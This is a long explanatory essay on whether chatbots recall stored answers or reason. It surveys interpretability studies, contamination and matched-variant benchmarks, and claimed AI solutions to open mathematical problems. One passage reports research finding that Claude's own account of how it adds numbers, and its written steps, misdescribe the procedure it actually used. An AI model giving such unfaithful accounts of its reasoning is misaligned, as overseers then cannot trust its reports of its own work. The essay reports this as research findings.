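∇L(x) describes how training on the document changes each weight, and ∇f describes how the model's prediction of the answer depends on each weight. A document has a large influence if it changes weights that the answer depends on. The matrix H measures how steeply the training loss rises when the weights move, and its inverse adjusts for how easily different combinations of weights change. To test the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-weight model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at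 random.

They then ranked five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by influence for each question. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. The larger model's figure was probably lower because its questions were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened). For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent for the smaller model and zero for the larger. These low figures weren't simply due to answers missing from the sample, because a search of part of it found steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had ranked lower.

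The documents that did rank high for mathematics tended to show a method. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes a slope from two points and an exam question with the formula. Such documents reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others similarly, whereas most factual questions had their own set of influential documents. This shared pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers tried questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, supplied ten times more of the top documents than expected from its share of the data.

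The main weakness is that the sample covers only a small part of the models' training data. Documents outside it could contain the exact solutions and have a large influence. Ruis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and the low influence ranking of the solution steps within the sample supports them. Their method also leaves out the attention mechanism and any effect of later fine-tuning. Within these limits, the study is good evidence that two 2024 models answered school mathematics questions by applying a method from their training text to new numbers, which fits Chollet's idea of stored programs well but doesn't fit a store of finished answers.

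If methods matter more than answers, useful training text doesn't have to come from people. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained on sequences that simple algorithms generate. Some types of these sequences significantly improved particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning. A computer can produce such sequences without limit, but the gains are in narrow skills, and the sequences wouldn't teach a model facts such as when the Beinecke Library opened.

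### Inside a two-step answer

Researchers can also examine the calculation itself, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their employer, Anthropic, released this small commercial model in October 2024. A single unit in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes the raw activity hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a second set of components to imitate parts of the network using "features", units that tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. In this replacement model, they can trace which features activate which others on the way to an answer.

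In one example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for a capital city to raise the probability of "Austin". A diagram like this is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing that model's activity partway through. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had stored the question and its answer as one piece would have no Texas step to replace. The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a simple association between the two cities as well as the two-step route.

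Each step is still a recalled fact. The model retrieved which state a city is in, then used that to select which capital to retrieve. This is more than finding a stored reply, but Kambhampati or Chollet would also expect it from a system that combines stored pieces.

The researchers found that the model computes 36 + 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, placing it in the nineties, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining them gives 95. The second route resembles a memorized table of digit sums, with at most a hundred entries, but those entries work for every addition problem. The feature for 6 plus 9 also became active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume, which depends on adding the volume number to the journal's starting date, a task that a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not help with.

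When asked how it added numbers, Claude describes carrying the one, as schools teach. That explanation is common in its training text but poorly describes what happened inside the model. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives another example, in which the model settled on the final number of a calculation first and then found steps that led to it. Written steps can help a model get answers right, but they aren't a dependable record of the procedure it used.

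The diagrams gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the replacement components imitate the original imperfectly. The interventions are stronger evidence because they change the real model and have a predicted effect. They show that a particular mechanism exists for a particular prompt, but not how often the model relies on such mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku also predates the reasoning models that now dominate mathematics and programming.

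### A bag of rules of thumb

We can't determine from a model's capacity whether it calculates sums or looks them up in a stored table. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. A table of all their sums needs at most 11 bits per entry, or 11 million bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, it would fit into about three million weights, and a model with 8 billion weights could easily hold it.

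In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found neither a stored table of answers nor a proper algorithm in several openly available models, including Llama 3 8B. A small share of the neurons accounted for most of the models' arithmetic performance, and each followed a crude rule. Some responded when the result lay in a certain range, others when its digits matched a pattern. For example, one neuron might boost every answer between 90 and 100, and another every answer that ends in 5. No single rule gives the sum, but many of them together boost the correct answer above the others. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules don't have to operate in any order.

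This agrees with the two routes in Claude, although the teams used different models and methods. It could also explain the early failures with large numbers that Chiang cited, because rules for numbers below a thousand, unlike the carrying method, don't extend to numbers of any length. A model like this has learned more than individual sums, but not the general procedure that a ten-year-old learns. The work covers short sums that the model answers in one go, whereas a model that writes out its steps can split a long sum into short ones.

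### Taking memorized text out

If stored passages and general skills occupy different parts of the weights, it should be possible to remove the passages and keep the skills. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues tried this on open models, mainly the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. They used how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, which is the same kind of information as the matrix H in the influence formula. If a direction helps with thousands of different texts, moving the weights along it raises the loss on all of them, so the direction is steep on average. If a direction serves a single memorized passage, it is steep for that passage and flat for everything else, so its average is nearly flat. The team deleted the flat directions and kept the steep ones.

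After the edit, the model reproduced much less of its training text but still wrote coherently. In one example, the prompt was a fragment of website boilerplate about saving items for later. The original model continued with "item has been saved to read later from any device", while the edited model wrote "item is currently saved to", followed by a loose variation. Another method of removing memorized text left the model repeating the word "measure".

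Logical reasoning held up, and so did answering questions about a text in the prompt. Recall of facts without such a text got worse, as one would expect, and so did arithmetic. The team suggests that the model may have memorized many sums outright, or that exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. The bag of heuristics makes the second explanation quite believable, since a rule that responds only to certain results is specialized. Either way, "reasoning" is too broad a word for what the weights contain, because some of it seems to share mechanisms with ordinary language and some is closer to factual recall.

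Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, instead strengthened the pressure to memorize during training. They put 50 questions from each of five tests into the training data and left out the remaining 950 or so. Increasing the pressure raised accuracy on the included questions and left accuracy on the others roughly unchanged. This also suggests that storage and general skill are partly independent, at least in the small models in the experiment. The results for larger models need more caution because the paper lists OPT models with 250 million and 27 billion weights, and Meta released neither size.

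### Orbits without gravity

A procedure can also be accurate without capturing why it works. Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to tides, thrown stones and spacecraft. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits acquires knowledge like Kepler's or like Newton's.

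We can't tell from good predictions alone, because both kinds of knowledge produce them. The researchers gave the trained network a small amount of data on a new task and observed how it filled in the rest. They call this an inductive bias probe, because inductive bias means the assumptions a learner relies on when the data fit more than one answer. In the orbit experiment, the new task was to predict the force on a planet. A network that already worked with forces should need only a few examples, but this one did badly. The formula that best described its guesses made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another. In the board game Othello, similar networks tended to extrapolate from which moves were legal next, so they could treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same moves.

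The orbit model tracked planets accurately in systems it had not seen, so it wasn't retrieving stored answers. But it had learned something closer to a set of local rules of thumb than to a law, and such rules are of little use outside the task they were learned for. In the study, networks that did better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the same underlying structure.

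A network the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI's model from 2019) still hadn't learned a concept of force after training on as many as 20 billion tokens of orbit data, so more data of the same kind doesn't seem to be the remedy. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) connects this failure to the assumptions that engineers build into a transformer and its training. If that's right, the failure is specific to one design and one way of presenting the data, and doesn't show that training a network to predict can't give it deeper laws. A different design could do better on the same orbits.

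## What happens when familiar problems are altered?

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial chatbot's weights or training text, but they can test it on altered versions of familiar problems. A model that has only stored the answer to a known problem can't rely on it once the numbers or rules change, while a model that works the answer out should do about as well as before.

The comparison matters because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Most tests are public, and people copy them onto websites that crawlers later collect. To see how much this inflates a score, researchers write matched variants: new versions of known problems, equally hard, whose answers nobody can recall from the originals. They then calculate an accuracy gap:

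gap = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the matched variants

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 60 of 100 altered versions. Its score fell by 30 from 90, so about a third of its correct answers on the originals depended on something the alterations removed.

A gap can have causes other than recall. The variants may be harder than intended, perhaps because they need an extra step or larger numbers. Their wording may be less clear. If an altered problem needs a longer answer, the test may cut the model off before it finishes. A small gap can also mislead, since a model that has memorized a method can still apply it when only the numbers change.

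### New rules for old tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules as well as the numbers. They took 11 kinds of task and changed one convention in each. In base 9, for example, there is no digit 9 and one carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 is 82 rather than 81. Someone who understands carrying needs only a small adjustment, but remembered sums are no help. These are some of GPT-4's results when the researchers told it to think step by step:

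| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Percent correct, usual | Percent correct, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting what a program does | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Standard rules | A different rule for one attribute | 100 | 61 |
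| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard setup | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so random guessing would score 50 percent in the last row. To check that the model had understood the new rule, the researchers gave it easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90 percent of those right, so misunderstanding the rule explains only part of the gap in its addition scores.

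GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. If it had been adjusting the ordinary base-10 method, bases 9 and 11 should have been at least as easy, since they are closer to ten. But when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent in base 9 and reached 99.9 percent in base 8. The model could evidently solve most of the problems once it had examples of the procedure, though it often failed without them.

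Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist. They acknowledged that their variants may not be perfectly matched, because base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are longer on average. GPT-4 predates reasoning models, which may do better on altered problems, as o1 did on the disguised Blocks World problems.

### Fresh school arithmetic

A cleaner comparison keeps the rules the same and uses new problems. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. A typical problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a letter of a given length to two friends twice a week. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. They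 called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

The team took unusual care to match the new problems to the old ones. The writers followed the original set's distribution of solution steps, and the team discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

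The largest drop was 8 percentage points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model that fell from 43.7 to 35.7 percent. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 56.6 to 50.4 percent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a sufficiently capable model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has seen the test. The developers of the leading models may also have filtered the test out of their training data more carefully, but the researchers found a hint that this wasn't the main reason. Nearly every model from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems, but its largest did not, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

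The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the original test, using the average log probability per character. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores steps of a solution, and the researchers suspect that this training leaked information about the right steps. Such a leak can inflate a score even if the model has never seen the test questions. So can training on similar problems, or choosing whichever version of a model does best on the test.

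By June 2024, developers were reporting that their best models scored more than 95 percent on GSM8k. Soon after, in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Many smaller models lost several points, and their scores varied from one version to the next. GPT-4o stayed at about 95 percent.

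The larger drops came when the researchers added a remark that looked relevant but wasn't. In their best-known example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, but several models subtracted five. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and that of the preview version of o1 by about 17. This is a real weakness, though it isn't clearly one of recall. A model may have learned that every number in a school problem matters, which is usually true, and people also fall for trick questions. The versions with changed names and numbers match the original problems much more closely, and the leading models' scores barely fell on those.

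### Towers and boats

Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers also published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025, with Parshin Shojaee as first author. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of checkers along a line. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people in a small boat, with limits on who may be together. The fourth puzzle was Blocks World. A simulator checked the moves, and the model had to get the whole solution right.

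On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Neither kind solved any of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, began to write less reasoning, though they had tokens left. Even giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Many commentators took the results as proof that reasoning models only match patterns.

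The collapse looks less mysterious once we count moves. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 of them, and a single mistake spoils the answer. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% |

So a model whose skill at each move never changes would still seem to collapse somewhere between five and ten disks. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones aren't, and it doesn't explain why the models wrote less. But it shows that a sudden drop in complete solutions needn't mean a sudden loss of ability.

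Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, raised two further objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply he wrote with Claude's help. One was that the token limit was too low for the models to write out long solutions. Apple allowed up to 64,000 tokens, but if a move takes about ten tokens, a 15-disk solution takes about 330,000. A 10-disk solution takes only about 10,000, however, so the limit can't by itself explain failures at that size.

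The other objection invalidated some of the results. If the boat holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted the models as failing them.

Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. This shows that they had learned the procedure in some sense, but it's poor evidence against the retrieval claim, because programming textbooks have included that program for decades.

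Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The model still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it could give its moves in smaller batches. In River Crossing, it easily handled more than 100 pairs once the test included only solvable puzzles. The River Crossing collapse was therefore largely a fault in the test, but the Tower of Hanoi collapse was at least partly real.

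Neither collapse tells us much about recall, because a longer puzzle isn't a matched variant. Even for people, moving ten disks without a slip is harder than moving five. Apple's comparison between puzzles is more relevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The researchers suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That fits partial recall, although River Crossing moves may simply be harder to find.

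### Chess away from the openings

Chess makes it easier to vary familiarity, because databases record which positions people have played. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave models 1,500 positions as lines of text and asked for the best move in each. A third of the positions were familiar, each having occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. Another third came from playing ten random legal moves for each side. These still looked roughly like chess but didn't appear in the database. A program created the last third by placing pieces on the board at random.

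The players' rules are the same in all three groups, so the researchers rely most on whether the model's move was legal. The table gives the percentage of legal moves.

| Model | Reasoning | Familiar | Random play | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | None | 37.2 | 17.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | None | 85.6 | 72.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Minimal | 97.0 | 79.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Moderate | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |
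| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | Minimal | 99.8 | 91.8 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Off | 97.8 | 83.0 | 28.0 |

With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, every model got much worse as the positions became stranger. Even when the GPT models found legal moves on scattered boards at that setting, those moves were no better than random ones. The GPT rows use a slightly different notation for moves from the Gemini and Claude rows, but this matters little here.

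Pleiss and colleagues regard this as a failure to apply fixed rules in unfamiliar settings, but their further analysis complicates that conclusion. The player to move is in check in 54 percent of the scattered positions, compared with only 0.4 percent of the familiar ones. Check means that the king is under attack and the player must deal with it at once, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. Depending on the model, between 57 and 97 percent of the illegal moves on scattered boards occurred in positions with check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9 percent of the scattered positions with check and 0.9 percent of those without.

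Part of Claude's gap also comes from a failure to follow the required format. It started reasoning in prose when the instructions called for a bare answer, and 200 of its 500 answers on scattered boards hit the 1,024-token limit the researchers had set. They counted nearly all of those as illegal. Among its other answers, 54.3 percent were illegal, compared with 72 percent of all 500.

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap in legal moves between familiar and scattered positions from 62 percentage points to about 12. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that written reasoning mainly improves retrieval, because it cut the average loss per move by 77 percent in familiar positions but by 65 percent in scattered ones, where it used about five times as many tokens. This reading is strained, because a model that could only draw on stored positions would gain little from thinking longer about a board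 nobody has ever seen. On those boards, reasoning raised GPT-5's share of legal moves from 35 to 88 percent.

The quality of GPT-5's moves is better evidence that it still depends on familiar patterns. With reasoning, it lost on average about a tenth of a pawn per move in familiar positions, compared with the best move a chess program could find. On scattered boards it lost nearly two pawns per move, even when its moves were legal. But scattered boards are also tactically chaotic, and nobody has measured how much worse people play on them. A specialized chess program that had never seen a human game also did worse on these boards, though it made no illegal moves.

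### Reworded exams and renamed variables

Most tests have no equivalent of a chess database, so researchers often change the wording and keep the problem the same. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 100 questions twice, once in new words and once with indirect descriptions in place of names. Across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the original questions to 54.5 percent on the indirect versions. The two models with the highest original scores, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, each lost 14.6 percentage points.

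This is weak evidence, however. An indirect description adds a step, because the model must first work out who or what it refers to. GPT-4o, which wrote the variants, scored 9 points higher on them than on the originals. The average drop is 7 points in the paper's table by model but 11.5 in its table by subject, although both cover the same experiment. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 percent on the originals, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute that to an unusual form of memorization, but an error in reading the model's answers seems much more likely.

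They also report signs of memorization for 72.5 percent of a larger sample of 513 MMLU questions. Filling in a single missing word from a question could count as a sign. The researchers compared this with picking a word at random, but a good reader who had never seen the exam could guess many of the words from the rest of the sentence. Their web search produced a more cautious figure, finding both a good part of the wording and the correct answer for 13.8 percent of the questions. That shows how easily contamination could happen, but not that any model had learned those answers.

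In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 33 billion weights on 19 collections of coding tasks. They reworded instructions, or replaced variable names with random ones, in five increasingly strong steps. They defined a model's sensitivity as its largest drop in performance from one step to the next. For example, if performance goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.4.

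Most models stayed below 0.4 when writing code from a description. The exception was StarCoder, which reached about 0.8 on a collection called APPS. Its developers had included APPS in its training data, so the method seems to detect contamination in at least one known case. But sensitivity was low on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections that researchers had long suspected of leaking. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the general patterns in them, or may have seen so many copies that small changes no longer matter. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations. A model that answers wrongly however the question is worded would also score low, and a high score may come from a gap in knowledge instead of memorization.

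SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, had problems with both contamination and faulty marking. It consists of 500 bugs from real software projects, and a model must write a fix that passes the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct fixes.

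Contamination raises scores and flawed tests lower them, but the two faults may also interact. If a test accepts only a repair that resembles the original in some arbitrary detail, a model that remembers the original has an advantage over one that solves the problem independently. A rise from 80 to 90 percent on such a set could therefore come partly from better memory. The last few points aren't a reliable measure of skill, but the audit doesn't imply that models recalled most of the repairs they got right.

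### How much of a score recall can explain

Dividing a model's accuracy on the variants by its accuracy on the originals gives the share of its performance that it kept. This share was 89 percent (50.4 ÷ 56.6) for Phi-2, one of the models with the clearest signs of overfitting to GSM8k, and 82 percent for Yi-6B-Chat, which had the largest drop. So even if recall caused the entire drop, at least four fifths of these models' performance on school arithmetic didn't depend on having seen the particular problems. GPT-4 kept only 39 percent of its addition performance in base 9, because the change affected the method as well as the numbers.

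The gap in leading models depends on what changes. It has been close to zero since 2024 for school arithmetic with new numbers and names. Unfamiliar rules or situations can still produce gaps of tens of points when a model answers without much reasoning, as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 did in chess. Reasoning shrinks these gaps considerably. GPT-5 kept 88 percent of its legal moves on scattered boards, and most of its remaining errors involved check. None of these experiments included a model released after February 2026, so they don't show how large the gap is in the best reasoning models of late 2026.

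Chatbots therefore do rely partly on recall, which is a good reason to distrust a high score on an old public test. But this doesn't support the claim that they only find and reword existing answers, because a new, private problem has no existing answer to find. Kambhampati's and Chollet's versions of the claim fit the evidence better. Both expect a model to do well on familiar kinds of problems and worse on less familiar ones, which matches the results in base 9 and on scattered chessboards. A defender of retrieval can still say that the model blends stored methods. Changing a textbook problem can't refute this, because people had already written down a method for solving it.

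## Can chatbots solve problems whose answers are not yet written down?

An unsolved problem tests the retrieval claim better than an altered one, because nobody has written down a solution. But someone first has to confirm that the problem is unsolved, and in October 2025 an OpenAI executive publicly got this wrong.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".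 GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Olson was right about those ten problems, though finding papers that the list's keeper had missed is useful work. The label "open" was unreliable before chatbots were involved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people rediscovered or confirmed older solutions.

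A convincing claim of novelty therefore needs a search of the literature for earlier solutions and a check that the answer is correct. It also needs a record of what the system could look up, what its users told it, and what people contributed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, summarizes a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao made similar demands. Tao also complained that AI companies announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried or how much they spent.

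### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős, which the research institute Epoch AI launched in September 2026, addresses most of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site in August. He wanted the hardest and most interesting ones, each important enough for a human solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than for the obscure problems of 2025.

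A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core program checks every logical step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Another program checks that the model has proved exactly the statement Epoch supplied, without redefining its terms or assuming the result. The model works offline, with only mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers that ends in 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, without human help, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours.

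GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, solved two of the 68 in a pre-release version. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists all the successes:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
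|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers the largest member, N, can never fall below some fixed fraction c of 2ⁿ:

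N ≥ c × 2ⁿ

For {1, 2, 4, 8} the fraction is 8/16, or 0.5, and for {3, 5, 6, 7} it is about 0.44. The lowest fraction from earlier constructions was about 0.22. Astra proved that large enough sets can bring it as close to zero as one likes, so Erdős was wrong. The proof constructs such sets from a sequence of matrices (square tables of numbers). Bloom restated the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

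Recall is a poor explanation for these results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the models' published training cutoffs are no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. Astra also solved some problems in more than one way, whereas a model that had memorized a hidden solution would probably repeat it. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contained three.

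Still, Astra failed on 63 of the 68. Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of those, all unsuccessful, and spent more than $220,000 across all its attempts. The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of budget before it finishes translating it into Lean. When people formalized an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model, the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

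Other tests use problems whose answers are known but kept private. FrontierMath Tier 4, also from Epoch, has research-level problems with definite answers. The best score was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. OpenAI paid for the original problems, according to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, so Tier 4 is less independent than a test OpenAI had no part in.

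First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts at all ten problems in the first round. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and sent the 39 resulting proofs to expert referees, who didn't know which system had written which. The referees passed at least one proof for seven of the ten problems. The systems had no published proofs to copy, but the organizers had chosen problems with short proofs, which makes them easier than a typical open problem.

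### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that it can. In the paper's example, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inward, getting thinner and faster until the flow is no longer smooth.

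OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than Astra. Around 10,000 agents worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They generated about 130 billion tokens in roughly 88 hours, which is as much text as 1.3 million novels. Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

The agents had no known solution to copy, but they worked very differently from a chatbot answering one person's question. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and people steered them. OpenAI's staff told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff used another program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

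The origin of the ideas is also disputed. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumor that turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the problem, without viscosity. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumors about the proof's origins circulated before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the two men's work before they published it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the men's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. A search of the published literature wouldn't reveal whether that happened.

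Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Their paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), gives examples where the code sets stronger conditions than the written proof on how quickly certain quantities vary. The code therefore can't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

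The answer may still be right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, by a different route from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The claim is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who want to understand the proof can't yet rely on the paper written for them.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

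On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems, which works out to roughly one group of publishable results for every eleven problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI disclosed the number of problems and the computing used, as Tao wanted, but not the prompts. The company says its run of groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model that had a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

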